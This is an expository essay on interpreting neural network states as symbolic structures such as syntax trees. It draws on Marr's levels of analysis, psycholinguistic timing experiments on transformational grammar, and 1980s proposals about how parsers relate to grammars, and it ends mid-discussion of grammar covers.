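# Relating neural network states to symbolic structures without confusing levels of analysis

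## Model states, symbolic structures and Marr's three levels

Artificial neural networks compute with lists of numbers, while linguists, logicians and programmers describe language and reasoning with trees, formulas and rules. Researchers who look inside networks often combine the two vocabularies in sentences such as "this vector is the parse tree of the sentence". Such a claim can be read in at least three ways, depending on what "is" means. It could mean identity, as in "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", where one person has two names. It could mean that one thing stands in for another, as when chess players with a missing piece agree that the salt cellar is the rook. Or it could mean that a description fits, as in "the orbit of Mars is an ellipse", which is true to a good approximation, although the ellipse doesn't cause the planet's motion.

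In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) print a simplified syntax tree next to a network's vector for the same sentence. The tree has words at its tips and branches that group them. The vector is a list of about fifty numbers, beginning 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, with no visible grouping. McCoy and colleagues hypothesize that networks "implicitly realize" symbolic structure, and they avoid saying that the vector is such a structure. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) argues that any syntactic processing that emerges in a physical system will almost certainly not consist of parse trees or derivation rules, so a test for it should look at behaviour. One such test is whether the system can match brackets in cases that no machine with a fixed number of memory states can handle.

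### States and structures

A neural network consists of simple units connected by weighted links. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into the unit. Suppose two units with activations 0.5 and −1 feed a third through weights of 2 and 0.3. The third receives (2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.7, and a fixed formula turns that sum into its own activation. Engineers arrange the units in layers, each feeding the next. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training sets the weights, while the activations change with every input.

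Large language models are neural networks that use a design called the transformer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) follows a word through one. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, which update each vector with information from the text before it. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both animals and sports, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. A *model state* is the set of values that the internal units hold at some point in this process, such as the vector for "bat" halfway up the stack.

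A *symbolic structure* consists of discrete elements combined by rules. The syntax tree of "the cat likes the dog" groups the words as ((the cat) (likes (the dog))), and each word is either inside a group or outside it, never partly inside. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates such trees. One rule might let a sentence consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might let a verb phrase consist of a verb and a noun phrase. Because some rules can apply to their own results, a small grammar can generate infinitely many trees, such as those for *she knows that it's raining*, *he believes that she knows that it's raining*, and so on. Computer programs are symbolic in the same sense, because they have named variables, each with a definite value at each step, and instructions that change those values.

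### The cash register

Whether anyone could find such a structure in a network depends on what it was meant to describe. The usual way to sort this out comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

At the *computational level* the theorist asks what function the device computes and why that function suits the task. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. Addition suits the task because it satisfies the rules we expect shopping to follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should not change its cost. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles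 and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent zero. The register does not multiply the prices because multiplication would not satisfy all these rules. Readers of Marr often discuss what is computed but leave out why, and *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* criticizes the philosophical literature for this omission.

The four rules narrow down the function but do not fully define addition, although Marr thought they did. Mallory (2024) points out in *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level* that the rules hold in every abelian group, which is any set with an operation that obeys them. For example, a register with a three-digit display that rolls over from 999 to 000 would satisfy all four rules, even though it would give 600 + 500 = 100. To rule it out, we need a further requirement that any shopkeeper would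 make, that adding the same item to two baskets never makes the more expensive basket the cheaper one.

The *algorithmic level* concerns how the device represents numbers and what steps it follows to get from input to output. Marr's register uses Arabic numerals and the procedure children learn at school. In each column, the procedure adds the two digits, *a* and *b*, and the carry from the right, *c*. It writes down the last digit of *a* + *b* + *c* and carries 1 to the next column if the sum is 10 or more, otherwise 0. For 347 + 415, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1; the tens give 4 + 1 + 1 = 6; and the hundreds give 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, for a total of 762. The carry is a variable of this procedure but not part of the theory of addition, which holds equally for someone who works in Roman numerals.

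The *implementation level* is the circuitry: which wires and transistors hold the digits, and how the current in one changes the current in another. (In an earlier paper, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four levels, with an extra one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.)

Suppose one cash register adds prices in decimal, column by column, and another converts them to binary (37 becomes 100101), adds them, and converts the total back to decimal. Both compute the same function for the same reasons, so they agree at the computational level, but their algorithms differ. To add 3 and 1, the decimal register carries nothing, while the binary one carries twice (11 + 1 = 100). A customer who sees only the correct totals cannot tell which algorithm a register uses.

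A fault might reveal which algorithm each register uses. If the decimal register loses a carry, the total is 10, 100 or 1,000 cents too low; if the binary register loses one, the total is too low by 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two. Marr used this kind of evidence to study vision, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways. Experiments on perception persuaded Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, and supported a second one. Their computational theory stayed the same.

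Devices can also share an algorithm but be made of different materials. A child adding from right to left with a pencil may follow the same steps as the decimal register's transistors. Marr gives the more extreme example of a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* to mean that different mechanisms can carry out the same function or algorithm.

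A language model that completes "347 + 415 =" performs the same function as a cash register, addition, but researchers disagree about its algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into two main camps, one holding that models use a real procedure and the other that they use a "bag of heuristics". *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for separate digit positions, which resembles the method taught in school. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that the states leading to a given output digit gather in one region and separate within it according to the incoming carry. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a quite different algorithm in three mid-sized models, in which the model represents each number as a point on a kind of helix and combines the helices to get the answer. These studies do not all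 concern the same models, so more than one of them may be right. Correct totals cannot settle the question, because each of these algorithms would produce them.

### Which level a tree or a vector belongs to

Marr's levels are relative to the system being analyzed. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies all three to a game-playing program as a whole and then again to the visual network inside it. The choice of system matters for language models too. Relative to the chip that runs it, a transformer's matrix multiplications are a well-defined algorithm. When the analysis concerns a parse tree or a column of digits, the transformer's vectors are more like the voltages in a register, because they belong to the implementation, and how that implementation relates to the symbols is the question in dispute.

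Symbolic structures can also belong to different levels. Marr placed the linguist Noam Chomsky's grammar at the computational level, as a theory of what the syntactic analysis of an English sentence should be, not of how anyone arrives at it. Hamrick and Mohamed use syntax trees as their example of an algorithmic-level hypothesis, about the representations a language system builds when it parses. Both uses are legitimate. Griffiths and colleagues note that a formalism does not commit its user to a level. Formal logic, for example, can characterize the ideal solution to a problem or serve as a hypothesis about the steps people go through in their heads. Someone who identifies a vector with a tree therefore has to say which level the tree belongs to. Critics call the identification a category error when the tree belongs to the computational level, because it then treats a thing of one logical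 type as if it were of another.

### Functions in extension and in intension

The phrase "computes the same function" is ambiguous, and this has caused much trouble in linguistics. Mathematics students today learn that a function is a set of input-output pairs, a definition that *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* traces to Peter Lejeune Dirichlet in 1829. The logician Alonzo Church instead called a function "a rule of correspondence", as quoted in *Introduction to the λ-calculus* (2024). The set of pairs is the function *in extension*, and a particular way of specifying which output goes with which input is the function *in intension*.

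An example from the linguistics blog post *'I' Before 'E'* (2012) makes the difference plain. Take the two formulas |*x* − 1| and √(*x*² − 2*x* + 1), with *x* a whole number. For *x* = −2, the first subtracts 1 to get −3 and drops the sign, giving 3. The second computes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and takes the root, which is also 3. They agree for every other *x* as well, because *x*² − 2*x* + 1 is the square of *x* − 1. In extension there is one function here, and in intension there are two. (Philosophers of language often use "intension" for something coarser, the values a function has in every possible world. By that standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) warns, *x* + 1 and (*x* + 2) − 1 do not differ even in intension, since arithmetic is the same in all worlds. The debate about grammars uses the logicians' finer sense.)

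The finer sense of "function" is useful for describing real registers, which show an error when numbers exceed some limit. Giving a register more memory changes its set of input-output pairs, but on Mallory's account it still computes the same function in intension, addition. On that account, descriptions at Marr's computational level are intensional. *'I' Before 'E'* reads Marr's word "function" extensionally, but allows that a good description at that level soon goes beyond a list of pairs.

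An intension is also not necessarily the algorithm a machine runs. A shop's manual might define the correct total as whatever the school procedure gives, and the binary register would meet that definition without ever carrying a decimal 1. Chomsky, whom Mallory quotes, regards a speaker's language as a function in intension. Two grammars with different rules can generate the same sentences, which leaves open what it would mean for a speaker or a network to have one rather than the other.

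### Three readings of "is"

Suppose an engineer points into the decimal register and says, "this voltage is the carry." In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that a system computes addition if there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers such that, whenever it goes into the state mapped to *n* and then the state mapped to *m*, this causes it to go into the state mapped to *n* + *m*. One can write a similar condition for carries. The literature has no settled names for the different interpretations of the engineer's remark, so this report uses the following labels.

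On the *identity reading*, the voltage is the carry, and the circuit's switching is the carrying rule. In each case, the engineer and the arithmetic teacher have different names for the same thing.

On the *realizational reading*, the voltage realizes the carry because a stated mapping pairs high voltage with 1 and low voltage with 0, and pairs the voltage's causes and effects with the steps of the column procedure. The voltage and the carry are still distinct, and the remark is true if the mapping holds while the register runs.

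The *indirect realizational reading* fits the binary register better. On this reading, the register's states realize a different procedure, a binary one with no decimal carry. The decimal procedure still characterizes what the register does, since it gives the correct total for any two prices within the register's range.

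## Why a computational description is not a state of the machine

In the 1960s several psychologists treated the rules of a grammar as steps that a listener's mind carries out, and tried to time them. After some early successes, their predictions failed, and linguists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what the failure showed.

### Timing the rules of a grammar

The psychologists took their rules from Chomsky's transformational grammar, in which some rules built a basic tree for a sentence and others, called transformations, rearranged that tree. *Jane liked the old woman* needed few transformations. The passive, *The old woman was liked by Jane*, needed one more, as did the negative, *Jane did not like the old woman*. The passive negative, *The old woman was not liked by Jane*, needed both of the extra transformations.

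Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, called the psychologists' guiding idea the *derivational theory of complexity*. On the strongest version of the theory, the number of rules the grammar needs to generate a sentence measures how hard that sentence is to understand. Sentences that need the same number of rules should be equally hard, and those that need more should be harder. This would follow if listeners ran through the grammar's operations in their heads, for example by using the grammar to generate candidate sentences until one matched what they heard (analysis by synthesis). It would also follow if each operation in the grammar merely had some counterpart in the listener.

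George Miller, Kathryn McKean and Dan Slobin ran the first test, which Miller published in 1962. Participants had to match each sentence in one column with its counterpart in another. In one pair of columns the counterpart of an active sentence was its passive, in another its negative, and so on. (The experimenters also had people look for unchanged sentences in a scrambled list, to measure how long the searching itself took.) Four of the six kinds of pairing required one transformation: active with passive, active with negative, and the passive negative with either the passive or the negative. The other two required two transformations. Getting from an active sentence to its passive negative requires applying both, and getting from a negative to a passive requires undoing the negative and then applying the passive. The theory therefore predicted that these two pairings would take longer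 than the other four and about as long as each other, and Miller and his colleagues found that order.

Miller and McKean (1964), in *A chronometric study of some relations between sentences*, refined the experiment. Participants controlled how long each sentence stayed on display before they transformed it, and Miller and McKean compared these times with the times for sentences that needed no transformation. Changing between active and passive took more extra time than changing between affirmative and negative, and changing both took roughly the sum of the two extra times, as one would expect if people did one operation and then the other. This was the best evidence the theory ever had. However, the strongest version of the theory counted the passive and the negative as one transformation each, so they should have taken the same extra time. Differences in the construction of the verb all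 took about the same time, and their times did not add up. Miller and McKean had also asked people to transform the sentences. Doing so on request may well take time, but it does not follow that people transform sentences when they simply listen.

*The role of grammars in models of language use* (Berwick and Weinberg, 1983) describes an experiment by Slobin (1966) that used a task closer to ordinary comprehension. Participants looked at a picture and judged whether an active or passive sentence about it was true. The passives should all have taken longer, but only "reversible" ones did, such as *The boy was hit by the girl*, where either person could have done the hitting. Passives such as *The flowers are being watered by the girl*, where only the girl could be doing the watering, took no extra time. Both kinds of passive have gone through the same transformation, so the transformation can't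 explain why one kind takes longer than the other.

Additional transformations also seemed to make some sentences easier to understand. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, recalls a sentence that Fodor and Garrett used in 1967: *The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed*. The sentence is hard to follow, but people found it easier than the same sentence without "first" and "tired", even though the grammar needed extra transformations to insert the adjectives. Presumably the adjectives help listeners work out which noun goes with which verb. Similarly, *It is obvious that Fred loves Mary* is easier than *That Fred loves Mary is obvious*, although the grammar derived the easier sentence from a structure like the harder one.

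Kenneth Forster and a colleague later challenged Slobin's result. They found that passives did take longer when people had to decide whether a sentence was intelligible and grammatical, and that reversibility made no difference once the sentences were equally plausible. Berwick and Weinberg take no side on this, but argue that the grammar could survive even if Slobin were right. The prediction that passives take longer assumes that people use a transformational grammar, that the listener's parser (the part of the mind that works out sentence structure) has an operation for each rule, and that these operations happen one at a time, each adding to the total time. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

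Berwick and Weinberg keep the grammar but drop the assumption that operations happen one at a time. In their alternative parser, the passive form of the verb is a local cue. When the parser reaches "are being watered", it starts to connect "the flowers" with the object position while it is still attaching the verb to the tree. Because the two operations overlap, the passive needn't take longer to process than the active. Researchers therefore cannot use reaction times to choose between grammars until they have an independent theory of the machine that uses the grammar, including how long each of its basic operations takes.

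Even the number of rules was open to revision, while the participants' times stayed the same. According to Fortis, critics objected that Miller and McKean had miscounted, because a negative such as *Jane did not like the old woman* needs another transformation to insert "did". Chomsky's 1965 version of the grammar already had a marker for negation in the basic tree, and the results became defensible again as a measure of the complexity of basic trees.

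The experiments tested an intelligible hypothesis about how a grammar might be at work in a listener: the listener performs one operation for each transformation, and each operation takes time. This might have been true, but the data counted against it. The theory failed for that reason, and not because rules aren't the sort of thing that can take half a second. Whether a rule could be *identical* with an operation in someone's head is a separate question, which no timing experiment could answer.

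### What Chomsky and Marr took a grammar to describe

Chomsky had said in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), while the experiments were still going on, that a grammar described *competence*, what the speaker knows, and was not a theory of mental steps. When linguists give a sentence a certain derivation, he wrote, "we say nothing about how the speaker or hearer might proceed" to construct that derivation. That question belonged to the theory of *performance*, the actual use of language, which also depends on memory and attention. In a 1968 passage that Berwick and Weinberg quote, he added that linguists may describe a grammar as rules that apply in a certain order, but that this does not entitle them to read the order as a series of acts.

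Fortis suspects that this distinction partly served to protect linguistics from psychology. Chomsky had not always kept the two so far apart. In 1963, he and Miller wrote that a transformational model would be more plausible if people's performance depended on the number and complexity of the transformations. The psychologist Judith Greene worried in 1972 that linguists could count any convenient data as evidence about language and attribute inconvenient data to performance. Her complaint about evidence is fair. If timing data can never count against a grammar, linguists need to say what can. But the motive for a distinction doesn't make it wrong, and a description of what someone knows does differ from a description of what happens in their head when they use that knowledge.

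Marr sided with Chomsky in *Vision*, where he called transformational grammar "a true computational theory". He thought people had misread it because transformations look like computations. In Marr's scheme, a prediction about how long a passive sentence takes to process belongs at the algorithmic level, since two algorithms for the same function can take different amounts of time. A computational theory yields no such prediction until someone specifies an algorithm and a machine to run it.

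### The category error argument

If a grammar or a theory of addition is a computational description, then there is an argument against identifying it with any state of the machine, however well the machine performs:

1. A function has no time, place or causes.
2. A state of a machine has all three.
3. Many different states can serve one function.
4. So what is true of a state need not even make sense of a function, or the other way round, and anyone who identifies the two makes a category error.

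Addition isn't located in any cash register, it didn't begin when someone first switched one on, and nothing caused 3 + 4 to be 7. The same holds if we think of a function in intension, as a procedure. The steps of the school procedure for adding are ordered in the way the lines of a proof are, and no step happens at any time until somebody carries out the procedure.

A voltage is high in a particular wire at a particular moment because of what happened in other wires just before. A model state also has a time, a place and causes, although the usual notation hides this. The list of numbers that McCoy and colleagues print beside their syntax tree is as abstract as the tree, and anyone can copy it into a book. The state is the network having those activations, on a particular chip, while it processes the sentence.

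Many states can serve one function, as in the decimal and binary registers. If addition were identical with what goes on in the decimal register's circuits, it would presumably also be identical with what goes on in the binary register's. The two processes would then be identical with each other, which they plainly are not.

These premises rule out identity without any theory of categories. If "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" name one man, whatever is true of Twain is true of Clemens. The state has causes but the function doesn't, so they are not identical. Calling the identification a *category* error adds the claim that it is confused, not just false, and establishing that requires a test.

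In a 1938 paper, "Categories", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle proposed a test for whether two expressions belong to different categories. They do if there is a sentence with a gap in it that is sensible when one expression fills the gap and absurd when the other does. For example, "___ is in bed" makes sense with the name of a person but is absurd with "Saturday". A voltage and addition also differ in category by this test, since only a voltage can sensibly fill the gap in "___ peaked 40 milliseconds after the customer pressed the key", and only addition can fill the one in "___ gives the same result in either order".

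The test has well-known problems. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart pointed out in 1953 that "The seat of the ___ is hard" makes sense with "chair" in the gap but not with "table", and nobody wants to say that chairs and tables belong to different logical types. The gapped sentences should therefore concern something very general, such as whether a thing has a date or a cause.

Smart raised a deeper difficulty in 1959, while defending the view that experiences are brain processes. Critics had objected that a brain process can be swift or slow, but it makes no sense to call the experience of seeing yellow swift or slow. Smart replied that people may not have given sense to such talk yet, and that the experience and the brain process could still be the same thing.

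This reply has some force against comparisons of trees and vectors. One can average two vectors by averaging their numbers, and although averaging two syntax trees sounds absurd, a mathematician could define an average for trees if anyone needed it. The reply has much less force against claims about time and causes. A function is the same function in every run, whenever and wherever the run happens. Someone who gave addition a location would be describing some device's adding rather than addition itself. The ordinary concept of an experience, by contrast, doesn't rule out that an experience has a speed. The argument therefore seems to me stronger for functions than for minds, to which Ryle applied it.

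Mistaking a computational description for a state of the machine is different from making an ordinary false identity claim. Suppose an engineer points to a wire in the decimal register and says, "this is the wire for the units carry", when it is actually the wire for the tens carry. Any description that makes sense for one wire also makes sense for the other, so the engineer can correct the mistake by pointing to the right wire. If the engineer says "this wire is addition", pointing to a different wire won't help. Likewise, a researcher who fails to find a network's record of a verb's subject in one layer can sensibly look in the next, but no layer could be the grammar of English.

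In Ryle's best-known example, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way the buildings and people they have already seen are organized. Pointing at one library and calling it the university would be the same kind of mistake. The colleges do make up a university because of how they work together, and network states might similarly make up a grammar without any single state being a grammar.

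### Merge and the brain

Mallory applies this kind of reasoning to current linguistics. Many recent grammars have a basic operation called *merge*, which combines two items into a larger one. It combines "the" and "dog" into [the dog], then "likes" and [the dog] into [likes [the dog]], and then adds [the cat] to form the sentence [[the cat] [likes [the dog]]]. Several neuroscientists have looked for merge in the brain. Angela Friederici has assembled evidence that it takes place in part of BA44, in the inferior frontal gyrus. Elliot Murphy has proposed that faster and slower rhythms of brain activity realize it together.

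Chomsky wrote in 2007 that a generative system has no temporal dimension. He compared it to a formal proof, which "begins" with axioms only figuratively. Mallory concludes that if merge is a logical operation outside space and time, it does not take place in the inferior frontal gyrus. He writes that "logical abstractions don't show up in fMRI scans", and finds it striking that in 2017 Chomsky nevertheless agreed with Friederici's findings.

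The conclusion is conditional, and there are two ways to avoid it. One is to deny that merge is timeless. Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot treat it as an abstract description of what the parser does when it builds structure. The neuroscientist David Poeppel and the linguist David Embick complained in 2005 that linguists treated their computations as if nobody performed them in real time, and that they did so more for historical reasons than for good ones. The other way is to read "merge occurs in BA44" as "a process occurs in BA44 that realizes merge". We speak this way about addition, which is also timeless, when we say that it happens in a chip.

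To relate a grammar to the brain, someone has to find a process with the right steps, but the grammar's steps can come in a different order from the listener's. To derive *What did the kitten swallow?*, the grammar first combines "swallow" with its object, "what", and later moves "what" to the front. A listener hears "what" first and has to start there. Brain scans may well show where people combine words into phrases, but showing that this combining is merge, the grammar's operation for building phrases, takes a further argument.

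### Two doubts about Marr's classification

So far the argument has followed Marr in treating a grammar as a computational theory. Mallory denies that it is one, for two reasons.

One reason is that Marr's computational level describes performance. A theory at that level characterizes what a device does as a mapping from one kind of information to another. A listener, for example, might be described as mapping sounds to structures. The linguist's function starts from words that already carry detailed lists of their grammatical features, whereas a listener gets an unlabelled stream of sound. According to Mallory, generative linguists use a procedure to characterize a state, the knowledge of a language, while a theory like Marr's is a static characterization of a process.

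Chomsky has changed his position more than once on whether Marr's levels apply to language. He accepted Marr's classification in 1982, said in 1995 that the levels "do not apply here at all", and endorsed them again in a 2016 book with Robert Berwick. In 2023 he and several colleagues wrote that we understand internal language at a computational level, but that it has no algorithm because it is not a process. Mallory considers this a non-standard use of "computational level", since Marr used the term for the description of a function that some algorithm computes.

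The linguist Manfred Krifka has tried to keep the classification by defining the level more broadly. He suggests that a grammar may idealize our linguistic abilities as Peano's axioms, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, idealize our ability to do arithmetic. Mallory replies that such abstract descriptions support few conclusions about the machine. A cash register computes sums, but it can't derive a proof from Peano's axioms. If a device multiplies using the Karatsuba algorithm, a fast method that splits large numbers into parts, we can infer that it can also add, because the algorithm requires addition. We can't infer this merely from the fact that mathematicians often define multiplication in terms of addition, and one system of arithmetic has no addition.

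Mallory's other reason is that grammars fix the structures they output. The sum of 1 and 1 is 2 whatever any register displays, so we can compare a register with arithmetic and find that it is broken. A sentence, according to most generative linguists, has its structure *because* a speaker's grammar assigns it that structure. There is no independent standard by which the speaker's grammar could be computing the wrong function. Vision is like the register in this respect, since the world isn't three-dimensional because our visual system represents it that way. (A few philosophers and linguists, such as Jerrold Katz, hold that linguistic structure exists independently of minds, and they would reject this reason.)

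Both reasons are weaker for language models than for people. A language model is an input-output device, so a theory of what it does with a string of words is a theory of performance in Marr's sense. English speakers also had their grammars before anyone trained a model on English text, so those grammars provide an independent standard for the model. If a model took *The old woman was liked by Jane* to mean that the old woman did the liking, it would be wrong about English. Marr's classification may therefore fit a grammar better when the grammar describes a language model's task than when it describes a speaker's knowledge.

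The category error argument doesn't depend on whether a grammar is a computational description in Marr's sense. It needs only the claim that a grammar describes something without time, place or causes, and Chomsky's comparison with proofs supports that claim either way. The argument is also compatible with Mallory's view that a grammar characterizes a mental state, because a grammar can characterize a state without being one.

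### Particular events

A defender of identity can answer that the argument is about types, while identity may hold between tokens. The word "banana" contains three types of letter but six tokens. Similarly, addition in general is not a state of anything, but each particular *adding*, such as the register's adding 347 and 415 at noon today, may be the same event as a certain pattern of switching in its circuits. Jerry Fodor, who had worked on the sentence experiments, defended a view of this kind in 1974, using money as his example. People can pay by handing over shells, handing over dollar bills or signing a cheque, so no physical type of event corresponds to payment, but each payment may still be a physical event.

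This *token identity* is compatible with all three premises. The adding at noon has a time, a place and causes, just like the switching. Token identity also allows for many different mechanisms that can add. But the reply cannot show that a state is identical with the function, the rule or the tree. At most, a network's state while it reads *the cat likes the dog* could be identical with a particular *representing* of the tree, just as an inscription on a page is a particular writing of a word.

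Token identity also leaves open which switching events are additions. Something must make this pattern of current an addition of 347 and 415 and not just a warming of the circuit board. The obvious candidate is a mapping from the register's states to numbers that holds across many different sums. A defender of token identity therefore needs the same mapping that the realizational reading requires. On Chomsky's 2007 view, no event ever counts as a merging, so there are no particular mergings for brain events to be identical with, and the token identity reply is unavailable for merge.

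### Shorthand

Another reply is that nobody means "the vector is a tree" literally. People say that a register "carries the one", and mathematicians say that the ordered pair (*a*, *b*) *is* the set {{*a*}, {*a*, *b*}}, although other sets would work equally well. This is harmless because everyone knows that the set encodes the pair, and nobody uses any property of the set that the encoding doesn't need. Calling the vector a tree may be harmless for the same reason.

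Saying that a vector is a tree is probably often harmless shorthand, and then calling it a category error is pedantic. A researcher who can state which features of the vector stand for which parts of the tree can replace the shorthand with the full claim at any time. The shorthand causes errors when people use it to infer, without further argument, that the machine shares a property of the symbols. For example, they might conclude that a listener must take five steps because a derivation has five, that Merge must happen in a single place because it is a single operation, or that a vector must have separable parts because a tree has sharp boundaries between phrases. These conclusions might be true, but they are empirical claims about the machine, and the shorthand makes them look like consequences of the grammar.

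### Blurred levels

The last reply casts doubt on Marr's levels themselves. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls them a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, a programming term for a simplification that fails to hide the details it was supposed to hide. Angelou writes that where to draw the line between levels tends to be a choice that needs justification.

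Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use all three levels but think the boundaries between them are blurring. They write that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. In a conventional computer, one can read the program separately from the circuits that run it. Nobody wrote a separate program for what a language model learns, and whatever procedure it follows exists only in its weights and activations. They also see the line between the computational and algorithmic levels blurring, because researchers now ask what the best process would be, as well as the best solution. For example, researchers ask how many extra tokens a language model should generate before it answers, given that each one takes computation.

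The argument contrasts functions with states, so a blurred line between algorithm and implementation matters little here. A blurred line between the computational and algorithmic levels is more relevant. It arises when theorists include things like the resources that thinking uses in the statement of a problem. But a function that takes those resources into account still doesn't occur at a particular time or place.

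Ku and colleagues also report that GPT-4, when asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. How common a number is in text has no bearing on the correct count. We can describe this as a failure to count only because we can define the counting function independently of what the network's states do, even if it is unclear where the network's algorithm stops and its implementation begins.

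Still, the reply means that Angelou's demand for an argument applies to critics as well, because a syntax tree can belong to the computational or the algorithmic level, and in a network it may be hard to say which. A critic who calls "this vector is the parse tree" a category error assumes that the tree belongs to the computational level, and needs to show that it does. If the researcher meant the tree as a hypothesis about how the network processes the sentence, the better objection is that nobody has yet said which states and causes in the network correspond to which parts of the tree.

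## What it takes to realize a grammar: proposals of the 1980s

By 1980 few researchers still expected listeners to perform one timed operation per transformation, as the derivational theory of complexity had assumed. Many still believed that listeners have a grammar in some sense, but it was unclear what that meant. Since different grammars can generate the same sentences, which one a speaker has must depend on some further fact about the speaker. In the 1980s, linguists and philosophers made several proposals about what that fact could be, which later writers have mostly revised or attacked.

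### How closely a parser must follow a grammar

Berwick and Weinberg use *type transparency* for the condition that a parser's organization mirror the grammar's "rather exactly", and point out that this condition comes in several strengths. On the strictest version, the one behind the timing experiments, the parser needs exactly four operations to analyse a sentence that the grammar derives with four transformations. On a looser version, the parser has to keep the grammar's distinctions but may add others. It might then take seven or eight steps where the grammar takes five, as long as a more complex derivation always means more work for the parser.

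In 1978 the linguist Joan Bresnan proposed a still looser match, in which the parser's operations needn't correspond to individual rules, but different types of rule must correspond to different types of operation. In Bresnan's grammar, passive verbs have entries in the mental dictionary, while a rule of syntax connects the "what" of *What did the kitten swallow?* with its place after the verb. A parser would preserve this difference if it retrieved passives from memory but worked out questions as it went. Retrieval might be quick, which would explain why Slobin's participants took no longer with some passives than with actives.

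Fodor, Bever and Garrett proposed a still weaker condition. They thought that listeners recover both the basic tree and the rearranged tree that the grammar assigns, but may get from one to the other by any means. According to Berwick and Weinberg, a parser that meets any of these conditions still works "in the manner of" the grammar. Chomsky's 1968 position was weaker than all of them, because it required only that the grammar specify which structures a parser should find.

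Type transparency is attractive because it would let laboratory evidence count for or against a grammar. If a rule makes the wrong predictions when built into a parser, the rule is wrong. Bresnan thought a grammar whose distinctions had no counterpart in the listener would not describe the listener's knowledge in any psychologically interesting sense. The danger is that researchers will test features of the grammar that nobody meant as claims about listeners.

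Berwick and Weinberg found an example in work by the psychologists Lorraine Tyler and William Marslen-Wilson. Participants heard a sentence fragment ending in "landing planes", which can mean planes that are landing or the act of landing them. They then saw the word ARE, which fits only the first meaning, and read it aloud. They took 519 milliseconds to start speaking after *If you walk too near the runway, landing planes* and 555 after *If you've been trained as a pilot, landing planes*. Tyler and Marslen-Wilson concluded that meaning affects decisions about syntax before a sentence ends. They took this as evidence against basing a theory of comprehension on transformational grammar, in which one component builds the tree and another then interprets it.

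Berwick and Weinberg accept the result for the sake of argument but reject the inference. Grammarians separate syntax from meaning by stating syntactic rules without semantic concepts. This is a claim about kinds of knowledge, and a listener could use both kinds at once. The order of the components in the usual diagrams is "merely a convenient way of writing things down on paper".

A defender of type transparency can reply by saying in advance which features of the grammar should carry over to the parser. Experiments can then test the condition. In 1983, Berwick and Weinberg found no evidence that ruled out a fairly direct match, but they objected to requiring one.

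### Parsing with a different grammar

Their alternative comes from the study of programming languages, where designers often replace a language's official grammar with one that is easier to parse. One grammar *covers* another if it generates the same strings and if a rule-by-rule translation turns its parse of any string into the other grammar's parse. The translation replaces each rule with a fixed, possibly empty, sequence of the other grammar's rules and keeps those sequences in order.

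Consider a language whose only sentences are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. Grammar G describes it with two rules, where the arrow means "can consist of":

1. S → S *a*
2. S → *a*

G groups the string *aaa* as [[[*a*] *a*] *a*], always putting the earlier items together first. English possessives work similarly, since *Kim's mother's boss* is the boss of Kim's mother.

Rule 1 causes trouble for a *top-down* parser, which starts from S and predicts what should come next before it looks at the words. The rule allows an S to begin with another S, which can begin with another, so the parser can go on predicting forever without reading anything. To avoid this, the parser can use grammar G′, which has three rules: S → *a* R, R → *a* R and R → empty. R stands for "the rest", and the last rule lets the rest be nothing. The translation turns the first rule into G's rule 2, the second into G's rule 1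 and the third into nothing. For *aaa* the parser proceeds as follows:

| Rule of G′ | String so far | Translation into G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S → *a* R | *a* R | 2 |
| R → *a* R | *aa* R | 1 |
| R → *a* R | *aaa* R | 1 |
| R → empty | *aaa* | nothing |

The translated sequence is 2 1 1, the order in which the rules build G's tree from the bottom up. Rule 2 makes the first *a* an S, rule 1 joins that S to the second *a*, and rule 1 again joins the result to the third. But the parser's tree is [*a* [*a* [*a* [ ]]]], which branches to the right instead of the left. The parser never builds the group of just the first two *a*'s that G's tree contains. After reading them, it has only predicted that more may follow.

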